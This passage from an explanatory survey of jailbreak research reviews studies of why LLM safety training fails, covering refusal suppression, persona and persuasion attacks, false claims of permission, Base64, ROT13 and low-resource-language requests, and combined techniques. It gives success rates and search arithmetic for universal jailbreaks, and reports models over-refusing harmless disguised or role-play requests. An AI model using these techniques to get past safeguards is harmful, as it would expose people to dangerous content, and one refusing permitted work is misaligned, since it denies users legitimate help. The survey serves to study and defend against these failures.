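In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) applied similar methods to 24 types of jailbreak on Vicuna 13B, an open model that is easy to jailbreak. For each type, they averaged the difference that the jailbreak made to the model's activity to get a jailbreak vector. They then subtracted the vector for refusal suppression while the model processed other jailbreaks that had previously worked. The success rate fell to between 0% and 5% for every type, with 20 examples of each. When they subtracted a random vector instead, the success rate stayed between 40% and 100%. Jailbreaks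 that read very differently may therefore share some effects inside the model.

Ball and colleagues also found that refusal suppression, like most of the effective jailbreaks, lowered a signal of harmfulness at the end of the prompt. The drop could mean that the model represented the request as less harmful, which would count against competing objectives, or only that it was less inclined to refuse. The two are hard to separate because Ball and colleagues built the signal in nearly the same way as Arditi and colleagues built the refusal direction, and they note that adding it makes a model refuse. Two jailbreaks that asked for answers in a set format worked while the signal stayed fairly high, which fits competing objectives better.

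*HARC* (2026) measured the harm-recognition and refusal signals separately and found that attacks affect them differently. The DAN persona suppressed refusal but left harm recognition intact, as the competing-objectives argument predicts. PAIR, in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request to get it past another, suppressed harm recognition while the refusal signal stayed active. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals were strong once the model was writing its answer. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) likewise found that safety-related activity in the middle layers stayed substantial after attacks had bypassed refusal. Competing objectives therefore seem to explain some jailbreaks well and others poorly, even among prompts that a reader would group together.

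### Training a model to stop after a bad start

If models fail because they cannot stop once they have begun a harmful answer, developers can train them to stop. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. Standard training data lacks such examples, partly because they would look strange in ordinary writing. They mixed these examples with harmless instructions and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further. Harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token prefill, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a 40-token prefill. The model lost little general ability, as its win rate against a reference model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

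After the training, optimised suffixes still succeeded on 18.4% of requests, down from 36.5%. Being able to stop helps only if the model detects, while answering, that it should.

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, presented at ICML in 2025, extends this approach. It argues that direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, teaches refusal poorly. Its replacement trains the model to refuse even after it has begun an unsafe answer, and to unlearn harmful knowledge so that it has less to reveal if it starts to comply. The combination improved resistance to prefilling, optimised suffixes and attacks spread over several turns. A further version gives extra weight to typical refusal words. This may strengthen refusals in general, but users can target those same words by telling the model not to use them.

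*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead trains in stages. Its method averaged 9.0 on a measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe words in tokens 20 to 100 of an answer, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) works while the model is running. It inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, because the model's assessment of harm is much easier to read at that marker than at the words it has just written.

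Developers could also train models to judge a rule about wording together with the request it accompanies, rather than treating the rule as harmless by itself. Such training can easily make models too cautious. Wei and colleagues report that Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack they tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play, but it also refused a harmless control request placed inside the same role-play.

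### Ranking instructions by their source

Another defense is to train models to give some instructions priority over others. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text from a web page or a tool. Training uses examples in which a lower-ranked instruction contradicts a higher-ranked one, and rewards the model for following the higher one. If the system prompt forbids the cooking assistant to reveal the recipe and a user gives it a list of banned words, the trained assistant should still decline, but without using those words.

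The phrase "competing objectives" obscures the fact that a rule against apologies does not strictly conflict with safety, because the assistant can refuse without apologising. The conflict becomes unavoidable only when the user's rules exclude every form of refusal. The ranking then determines whether safety or the user's rules should take priority.

Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's helps less when the system prompt doesn't mention the dangerous topic. The user's rule then contradicts nothing in the system prompt, so the restrictions from safety training must rank above both the developer's and the user's instructions. Ranking also gives more power to anyone who can write the system prompt. Wei and colleagues tried a villainous persona on GPT-4 with 32 requests. It succeeded on none of them when the persona was in the user's message, but on 53% when it was in the system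 prompt. An attacker with the access that Timm and colleagues assume can write both the system prompt and the user's message.

The placement of an instruction does not always matter. Epifantsev and colleagues found that the instruction to reply with a letter worked equally well in the system prompt and in the user's message. But no other instruction contradicted it in their tests, so the result does not show which of two conflicting instructions those models would have followed.

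### Permission as a false fact

Claims of permission are harder to fit into this account. When a user bans refusing words, the secret recipe is still forbidden. But suppose the developer wants the assistant to help bakers, and a user falsely claims to be the head baker. If the assistant believes the claim, following instructions and avoiding harm both favour answering. The assistant then answers because it drew a wrong conclusion from false evidence, not because something suppressed its refusal.

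The distinction affects which defences can work. Training a model to stop after a bad start will not help much if the start is fine given what the model has accepted. Ranking instructions by source helps with orders and can prevent users from giving themselves the developer's authority. But "I am the head baker" is a statement about the world, and even a model that ranks sources perfectly must decide whether to believe it.

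How much weight a claim deserves depends on the stakes as well as on how many people lie. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who claim to be the head baker are telling the truth, and that giving a recipe to each of them does one unit of good. If each leak to a liar does ten units of harm, answering all 100 people does 95 − 50 = 45 units of net good. For a more sensitive recipe, where each leak does 100 units of harm, answering them does 500 − 95 = 405 units of net harm. A sensible rule could accept the claim for the first recipe and reject it for the second. The share of liars would also rise if people learned that the claim worked.

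False claims of permission might also work because models learn from text in which people defer to experts, officials and superiors. A mention of authority could then make a model more likely to comply without changing any judgement about whether the request is legitimate. If that were the main cause, mentions of authority that have no bearing on permission should work too.

### The Wharton persuasion study

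Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, provide the largest test of such cues. The group, based largely at the Wharton business school, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, so that the models worked through the request before replying. Each conversation asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, the researchers wrote one prompt that used the principle and a similar control prompt that did not. With 500 conversations for each combination, the total was

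3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 prompts × 500 = 126,000.

Another model graded each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose for all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added or changed | Control | Persuasive |
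|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | a famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | the model first answers an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | the user claims to have taken more trouble for the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | a sign that time is short | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | a statement that many others ask the same | 57% | 76% |
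| Unity | a relative asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |

None of these prompts tests a false claim of permission. The authority prompt comes closest, but the scientist in it never claims to be allowed an answer. The ten-point rise in compliance could reflect deference to her or a reasonable inference that a scientist has a legitimate purpose. The unity prompt separates these explanations better, because being someone's relative gives no permission to make a regulated substance. Compliance still nearly doubled, which is evidence that social cues can raise compliance without supplying a relevant fact.

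Commitment produced the largest rise, but in the published example the control prompt is a single question, while the persuasive version also includes an earlier exchange in which the model complied. The rise may come from that precedent as much as from anything like the human tendency to stay consistent. Without commitment, the average increase is about 12 points across the other six principles, compared with 16 across all seven.

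The overall rates do not measure how often these models help with dangerous requests in general, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which models in pilot tests had neither always refused nor always complied, so persuasion could change the result. They also warn against ranking the principles, because small changes in wording altered the effects. The control rates in the table range from 19% to 57% depending on the surrounding text.

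An earlier version of the study, on the older GPT-4o mini, found that compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%. The smaller effect on the newer models may reflect better resistance, but the researchers also changed the requests, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much reasoning helped. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that newer models comply much less when they detect a persuasion tactic, so the team had to make some cues less obvious. The published increases are therefore for prompts adapted to the models, and a more obvious attempt could reduce compliance.

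Meincke and colleagues do not claim to know why persuasion works, but they favour the explanation that models learn from human text which social cues tend to come before compliance, and that training on human ratings then rewards agreeable behaviour. A result they described to Dolan supports this. Telling a model that a survey of people favoured compliance made it more likely to comply, while a survey of AIs had no effect, even though neither survey bears on whether the user is entitled to an answer.

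## Why encoded and translated requests can slip past safety training

The cooking assistant may answer a request for the secret recipe encoded in Base64, even if nothing in the message competes with its training to refuse, such as a ban on refusals or a claim to be a baker. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, which occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover.

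One explanation is a difference in training data. Pretraining text includes source code, ciphers, puzzles and many languages, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples, mostly ordinary requests in widely used languages. A model can therefore learn to read a form of text without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it, and it follows those requests like any other instruction.

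Developers also teach instruction-following mostly with plain requests, yet models can follow instructions in Base64, so this argument is incomplete without a reason why refusing should carry over less well. Wei and colleagues suggest that an encoded request is too unlike anything the model learned to refuse. They inferred this from the models' behaviour because they had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude.

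Developers also cannot easily list in advance the forms of request that safety training misses. When Wei and colleagues had the models devise their own ways to disguise requests, Claude used Base64 and GPT-4 used Spanish with digits in place of some letters.

### Decoding the request, then failing to refuse

An encoded request succeeds only if the model works out what it asks and then does not refuse:

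P(success) = P(decodes) × P(does not refuse, given that it decodes).

This example uses invented numbers for three versions of the cooking assistant. The smallest decodes 5% of Base64 requests and reveals the recipe in 80% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 4% of the time. A larger one decodes 90% and reveals the recipe in half of those cases, so the attack succeeds 45% of the time. A third decodes 99%, but its developer has also trained it to refuse encoded requests, so it reveals the recipe in only 2% of those cases and the attack succeeds about 2% of the time. The smallest assistant is nearly as safe as the third only because it usually cannot decode the request. If the bakery replaced it with the larger one without extending the safety training, the attack's success rate would rise about elevenfold.

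Results from 2023, now of historical interest, show the same pattern. Wei and colleagues sent their 32 harmful requests in Base64 and in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet.

| Model and encoding | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3, Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
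| Claude v1.3, ROT13 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable of the three models, was also the least vulnerable to Base64 requests because it mostly could not read them. It failed even on a harmless request in Base64. It was not safer in general, since one popular role-play jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4.

With ROT13, GPT-4 gave a clear response to 12 of the 32 requests and complied with five of those 12 (42%). With Base64, it complied with 11 of 32 (34%). GPT-4 may therefore have been about as likely to comply under either encoding once it had decoded the request, and ROT13 may have worked less often overall because GPT-4 so often misread it. This is a rough inference from a few requests, and a model can also refuse a message without decoding it.

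The Base64 figures overstate the effect of encoding the request, because the prompt also asked for the answer in Base64. Encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time with GPT-4 and 0% with Claude, while encoding only the answer succeeded 6% and 3% of the time. Wei and colleagues suggest that what a model has already written of its answer affects whether it goes on to refuse, as in prefix injection. A Base64 answer does not begin with the familiar words of a refusal, so the attack probably exploited a gap in safety training and also made refusing harder by asking for Base64 output.

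Stronger models are still better at decoding than weaker ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to multiple-choice science questions. In transcripts from three of Anthropic's Claude models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

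### Languages with little training text

Translating a harmful request works on the same principle as encoding it. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. They sent each version to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and labelled them by hand as compliance, refusal or unclear. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English, but 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. The compliance rate was no higher than 14% in any of the eight languages with more training text.

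The study's best-known figure is 79% for four low-resource languages combined, where a request counts as answered if any of the four translations worked. If the four outcomes were independent, the individual rates would combine to 84%, so the 79% reflects the extra tries as well as the model's weakness in each language.

The attack's success varied between languages partly because GPT-4 reads some of them better than others. In Hmong, the attack succeeded on only 29% of requests, but 67% of the replies were unclear, often because GPT-4 identified or translated the text instead of answering it. Among clear replies, GPT-4 complied 86% of the time in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. If GPT-4 had learned to read Hmong better without more safety training, the attack might have worked more often in Hmong than in Zulu.

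Yong and colleagues also tried the Base64 attack, which succeeded on 0.2% of their requests, compared with 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests to an earlier version of GPT-4. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection since then. If so, OpenAI protected GPT-4 against one well-known encoding but left a much larger gap for translated requests.

Yong and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internals to find out why translation worked. *Minionese* examined the internals of three small open models, using 385 harmful requests, each paired with a matching harmless one, in 18 languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from about 8% in the languages with the most training text to over 70% in those with less. These rates count every answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if the model misread the request, so they are probably too high for languages the model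 reads badly.

For most languages, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even in languages where the models usually complied with the harmful ones. In those languages, the activity did not point strongly enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than guessing in the later layers. This suggests that a model may represent harm in a language without firmly connecting it to refusal, or may hardly represent it at all. But a classifier can pick up information that the model does not use, so its success does not prove that the model recognised the requests as harmful.

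Translation alone is much less effective on newer commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, Xhosa and Zulu. With single translated requests, only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, and its highest rate was 17%, in Zulu. They used only the 47 requests whose meaning was best preserved by machine translation, so garbled text is a less likely reason for the low rates.

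Translation gave no advantage in longer conversations, which spread the harmful aim over several messages. The average success rate was 73% in English and between 46% and 69% in the other languages. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lowest rates, in Xhosa and Zulu, to poor translation, and success rates were consistently higher where the translation was better. In those two languages, success rose by 12 to 13 points when native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves. But it also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, so the gain may have come from people adapting their messages to the model's replies.

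A broader evaluation, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that protection against jailbreaks was still generally weaker outside English. At least one model did particularly badly in Japanese and Korean, although both languages have plenty of training text. In Kiswahili, the two models tested differed by up to 31 percentage points in most categories of request, so the weakness depends on the model as well as the language.

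### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues conclude that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot distinguish a request for the secret bread recipe from a request for pancakes, so it must either let both through or block both. The same is true of a human reviewer who cannot read the message. On this view, making models larger does not solve the problem and may make it worse, because safeguards must also cover each new code or language a model learns.

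Tests of filters partly support this. In Waibl and colleagues' benchmark of 33 filters, general-purpose language models had a higher median detection rate than dedicated jailbreak detectors on three of four jailbreak datasets. They also raised fewer false alarms, flagging a median of 14% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 50% for the dedicated detectors. Waibl and colleagues think that many dedicated detectors react to the look of an attack, while general models draw on a broader understanding of text.

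Both kinds of filter did badly on ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form pictures of letters. The median filter caught 12% of these prompts, and the two filters that caught most of them also flagged most harmless ASCII art. The benchmark tests only filters, so a prompt that a filter missed would not necessarily jailbreak a model.

A filter must be able to read a request to judge it, but that ability does not guarantee a correct judgement. More capable filters did not reliably catch more attacks. Within a family of general-purpose models, the newer or larger ones mostly raised fewer false alarms, and sometimes they also missed more attacks.

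SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that a security researcher had used encrypted instructions to make Grok leak users' data, and that the method had also bypassed safety rules in Gemini. The instructions came from a web page the assistant was processing, so this was a prompt injection, not a jailbreak. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) also describes it as a prompt injection.

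### Catching the request after it has been decoded

Many current models reason in text before they answer, which gives a provider a chance to catch an encoded request even after it reaches the model. If the model writes out the decoded request in its reasoning, the request is in plain language again, and the model has been trained extensively to refuse harmful requests in that form. Timm and colleagues report that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more opportunity to notice the attack and a separate monitor can check the reasoning. For this reason they ran most models at a high reasoning setting, so their results do not measure how much the additional reasoning helps.

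Reasoning can also help the attacker, because a model that works through a cipher step by step is more likely to decode it. Zhu and colleagues found that more of their jailbreaks left Opus 4.6's accuracy nearly intact when it used extended reasoning. In the formula, reasoning may raise the chance of decoding but lower the chance that the model then fails to refuse. If reasoning raises the cooking assistant's chance of decoding from 0.60 to 0.95 and cuts its chance of failing to refuse from 0.50 to 0.10, the attack's success rate falls from 30% to 9.5%. If the chance of failing to refuse fell only to 0.40, the success rate would rise to 38%.

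Screening the output can also catch the attack. If the assistant decodes the request and writes out the bread recipe in English, a filter can check the answer without decoding Base64. The best output filters that Waibl and colleagues tested caught 94% to 96% of harmful answers. Those answers were in plain text, though, and a user can ask for an encoded one, which the filter would have to decode.

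Zhu and colleagues tested a classifier that Anthropic uses in its products, which reads the request and the answer together. They disguised 25 harmful biology requests with each of their jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier, but some complex ciphers did so in more than half of the tests, though they also made the model considerably less accurate. The researchers counted every exchange that the classifier did not block, whether or not the model had given a harmful answer. The result therefore supports the claim that a filter struggles with what it cannot decode, but it does not show how often the whole attack succeeds.

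### Encoded text as a warning sign

A safeguard can also flag encoded text without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter based on the average number of characters per token. A common word may be a single token, while an unfamiliar string breaks into many short ones. For example, a 120-character request in English might take 30 tokens, or four characters per token. In Base64, the same request is 160 characters long and might take 80 tokens, or two characters per token. A filter could flag anything below three. It would catch codes that nobody had thought to list, but it would also flag harmless encoded requests, such as one for a pancake recipe.

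Some models already behave like this. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, first in plain text and then with letters replaced by lookalikes. They put the disguised requests in a template that described the text as encoded. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Disguised, harmful | Disguised, harmless |
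|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When the text was disguised, Llama refused harmless and harmful requests equally often, so its refusals no longer depended on what the user wanted. Testing only harmful requests would not show this, because all four models look safe on disguised text by that measure, and Mistral looks much safer than it does on plain text. Zhang and colleagues also put plain-text requests inside the same template. They found that the template was the main reason two of the models stopped telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while the unusual letters were the main reason for a third.

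These results complicate the idea that safety training simply fails to reach unusual text, because here the models refused too much. Whether a disguise makes a model too lax or too strict depends on both the model and the disguise. Three of the models could read a different set of substitute characters perfectly, and two of them refused far fewer harmful requests than in plain text. Llama's refusals fell from 92% to 59% and Tülu's from 95% to 44%, as mismatched generalisation predicts. Mistral could not read these characters and refused every request, harmful or harmless.

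Further training improved one model's handling of disguised requests about as much as plain ones, so the gap between them remained. Zhang and colleagues followed the model through three published stages of training after pretraining. The difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text, and from 20 to 46 points in disguised text.

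Refusing all disguised text hurts a provider more when many legitimate users send it. Few people have an innocent reason to write with lookalike letters, although programmers do handle Base64. But a provider that treated low-resource languages as a warning sign would be refusing to serve their speakers, who number about 1.2 billion according to Yong and colleagues.

### Encoding against recent models

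Simple encodings now rarely work on small open models, partly because the models cannot read them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five such models without any added defence, and Base64 and ROT13 each succeeded on at most 1.5% of requests to any model. Removing the vowels, which leaves text much easier to read, succeeded on an average of 3.5% of requests across the models and on 9% for the most vulnerable one.

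*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) similarly found that none of the open models it tested could decode ROT13, and that Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either. Qwen2.5-14B could decode Base64, and about 21% of its answers to Base64 requests scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. *Fail-Closed Alignment* reports a Base64 success rate of 1.5% for the same model. The two studies used different requests and different criteria for harm, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large shows how much a low success rate can depend on how researchers define harm.

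Commercial models also vary in how well they resist disguised requests. In *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted every disguised request, while GPT-4o mini did not. The study suggests that Google may convert or screen text before it reaches the model, but this is a guess.

The best evidence on mid-2026 flagship models comes from tests of complete attacks rather than of encodings alone. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 attacks using encodings, translations, images of text and other techniques. They found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each attack combined several techniques, so it is unclear from these results how much the encodings contributed.

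## What happens when weak techniques are combined

In 2023, Wei and colleagues combined weak jailbreak techniques into three attacks and tested them on 32 harmful requests. Used separately, the techniques had succeeded on 22% to 38% of requests to GPT-4 and 0% to 38% of requests to Claude v1.3. The most elaborate combined attack succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude.

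| Combined attack | GPT-4 complied | GPT-4 refused | Claude v1.3 complied | Claude v1.3 refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three techniques | 56% | 34% | 66% | 19% |
| The same three plus one | 69% | 12% | 84% | 0% |
| The same four plus two | 94% | 3% | 81% | 6% |

The remaining answers were unclear. GPT-4 complied more often with each added technique, but Claude complied with just one fewer request after the last technique was added.

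Wei and colleagues repeated the test on 317 new requests because 32 is a small sample. GPT-4 wrote the requests, and the researchers kept only those that both models refused when asked plainly. They did not look at the requests until they had collected the answers, so they could not have tailored the attacks to these requests. The most elaborate attack succeeded on 93% of the requests to GPT-4 and 87% of those to Claude, while the four-technique attack succeeded on 86% and 89%. Success rates remained high, but the last two techniques added seven points on GPT-4, compared with 25 in the first test.

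### Reinforcement, interference and no effect

Two techniques reinforce each other if the combined attack succeeds more often than the better one does alone, and interfere if it succeeds less often. If the success rate is the same, adding the weaker technique made no difference to it.

An attacker could also send the techniques one at a time and hope that one of them works, which is a harder standard for a combined attack to beat. On GPT-4, the three techniques in the simplest combined attack had succeeded separately on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests. If their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on

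1 − (0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66) ≈ 61%

of requests. The combined attack succeeded on 56%, so by this standard it gained nothing. On Claude, the same calculation gives 48%, and the combined attack succeeded on 66%. Independence is a generous assumption, since some requests are probably easier than others whatever the technique, and with 32 requests neither gap is conclusive. But a combined attack can look impressive next to each of its parts and still be no better than trying them in turn.

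Combining techniques can produce large gains when an attack has to get past more than one obstacle. Suppose the bakery puts a filter in front of its cooking assistant. The filter lets through 5% of plain requests for the secret recipe, and the assistant answers 5% of the requests that reach it (both numbers are invented). Technique A only helps requests get past the filter, and technique B only makes the assistant more likely to answer.

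| Prompt | Passes the filter | Assistant then answers | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| A alone | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| B alone | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| A and B, without side effects | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| A and B, where A makes B hard to read | 90% | 3% | 2.7% |
| A and a second technique against the filter | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

The fourth row shows reinforcement, the fifth interference and the last no effect. Technique A looks nearly worthless when tested alone, because the assistant still refuses almost everything that A gets past the filter. A developer who tested techniques only one at a time would find a worst case of 4.5% instead of 72%.

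The obstacles that a combined attack overcomes can all lie within one model. The combined attacks that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023 used both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, so one part could make a refusal harder to write while another made the request unlike anything the model had learned to refuse. This would explain the gains from combining techniques, but they did not test every subset of the techniques, so they could not show which ones depended on each other.

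They also found that combined attacks can fail. The complex ones did not work on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not follow them, and it also failed on a harmless request presented in the same way. A popular role-play jailbreak that combined several techniques worked on most requests to GPT-4 but never on Claude, which resisted every role-play attack. Adding a technique that a model has learned to recognize and refuse can make an otherwise successful attack fail.

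### A test of every pair

Wei and colleagues designed their combined attacks to work, so their results show how strong a well-chosen combination can be, not how often combining helps. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how often it helps in *Compositional Jailbreaking* by pairing techniques mechanically. They took 12 common techniques, including translation, paraphrase and role-play, and for each one instructed a language model to rewrite text using that technique. To combine two techniques, they passed a harmful request through one rewriter and gave the result to another. Since order matters, this gave 12 × 11 = 132 pairs. They applied every pair to 520 harmful requests and tested the results on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model.

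Most techniques rarely worked alone. The average success rate was 7.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, 11.9% on DeepSeek's model and 14.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. One technique, which succeeded on 47% to 70% of requests, raised these averages considerably. The other 11 averaged between 3% and 10%.

A pair of techniques had to pass two tests to count as reinforcing. First, both had to be recognisable in the final prompt, which Bugnot and colleagues checked with a set of classifiers that averaged about 92% accuracy against human labels. Second, on the requests where both were recognisable, the pair had to succeed more often than either technique alone. An answer counted as a success only if it was unsafe and did what the original request asked.

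Between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed, depending on the model. No pair passed on all three models.

Techniques often interfered with each other before the prompt reached the target model, because the second rewriter undid the work of the first. If one rewriter adds stray symbols to the request for the bread recipe and the next turns it into a story, the second may also clean up the spelling. When the first technique was this kind of character-level disguise, often none of the resulting prompts contained both techniques. Techniques that changed the argument rather than the spelling lasted better, and one of them remained alongside its partner in an average of about 420 of the 520 prompts.

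Other pairs combined cleanly but rarely worked. In one group, both techniques were still present in an average of 338 prompts, but the attacks succeeded only 0.76% of the time. The techniques did not help with whatever was causing the model to refuse.

For some of the other results, whether a combination seems to help depends on the baseline. When Bugnot and colleagues applied the one strong technique after a weak one, the pair did worse than the strong technique alone, so adding the weak technique made the attack less effective. The pair still did much better than the weak technique alone, and that comparison by itself would suggest that the two techniques reinforce each other.

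The range of 5% to 14% depends heavily on how the researchers counted. For each model, they excluded every pair in which the number of prompts with both techniques intact fell below the median, which removed about half the pairs. Among the remaining pairs, about 10% to 28% reinforced each other. The excluded pairs might also have worked if someone had combined them more carefully. The median itself is a better sign of incompatibility. For DeepSeek's model it was 134 out of 520 prompts, so in half the pairs both techniques survived in at most about a quarter of the prompts.

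Some pairs that passed may not matter much, because the definition requires no minimum gain. Eight of the 12 techniques succeeded on less than 3% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, so a pair of these could pass by succeeding on 3%. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers measured each technique alone on all 520 requests but each pair only on the requests where both techniques survived.

The target models were old by 2026. Bugnot and colleagues chose them because they refuse most plain requests but are not so strict that every weak technique fails. This choice makes interactions between techniques easier to observe, but it also means the percentages cannot be applied to current models.

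The two studies are compatible. People who design a combined attack can place each part where it does not interfere with the others, while a rewriter working alone cannot. Wei and colleagues also combined three to six techniques, while Bugnot and colleagues combined only two. A randomly chosen pair will usually gain an attacker nothing, but attackers can keep the few combinations that work and discard the rest. How dangerous this is depends on how many effective combinations exist and how much effort it takes to find one.

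### Random and expert combinations against 2026 models

Timm and colleagues measured both in July 2026. A program randomly assembled 1,000 valid combinations from their 67 techniques, and one experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, specified another 500 by hand. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly. The red-teamer chose other ingredients that, in their experience, tended to work, without tailoring them to a particular model or subject.

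The aim was to find universal jailbreaks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each domain had 72 harmful requests, for a total of 360. Trying every attack on every request to all four models would have taken

1,500 × 360 × 4 = 2.16 million

attempts, so Timm and colleagues tested in three stages. They judged each attack separately for every model and domain.

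1. Each attack faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four to go further in that domain. This stage took 1,500 × 40 × 4 = 240,000 attempts.
2. The survivors faced 24 other requests from the same domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54 requests, counted as a universal jailbreak.

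The first stage is cheap but fairly reliable. An attack that works on 75% of a domain's requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight, while one that works on 20% has about a 6% chance. The first stage therefore rejects few good attacks and removes most of the bad ones before they cost much.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Share | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Share |
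|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also gave way to none of the 1,500 attacks.

This table includes an attack if it was universal in at least one domain. Most successful random attacks worked in only one domain, while many more of the expert attacks worked in three or more. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including the two that failed in other domains.

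Timm and colleagues say the expert's attacks produced roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as the random ones, but the expert set was half the size. Per attack, the expert's choices were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to work on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The test measured each technique's marginal lift, which is the success rate of random attacks that include the technique minus the rate of those that do not. It did not compare each combined attack with its parts, so lift is the closest it comes to the measure of reinforcement that Bugnot and colleagues used. The five techniques that the red-teamer favoured most, relative to random choice, all had positive lift. Five that the red-teamer never used had lift close to zero or below it. Random combinations therefore include techniques that do not help or that lower the success rate, and some of the red-teamer's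 skill lay in leaving these out. For some techniques, lift also varied between models and domains, which fits the earlier finding that pairs that help on one model often fail on another.

### From success rates to numbers of attempts

If a fraction p of random combinations are universal jailbreaks, an attacker who tries combinations at random needs 1/p tries on average to find one. That is about 16 tries for Grok 4.5 (p = 0.063) and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.018).

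Some attackers will be luckier than others. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an attacker needs n draws, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

This gives about 46 draws for Grok 4.5 and 165 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Either is a small number for a program to run.

The same equation helps to interpret the zeros. Suppose the true share for Claude Fable 5 were 1%. The chance of drawing 1,000 combinations without finding one that works would then be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so a share that high is very unlikely. The largest share that still leaves a 5% chance of finding nothing is the solution of

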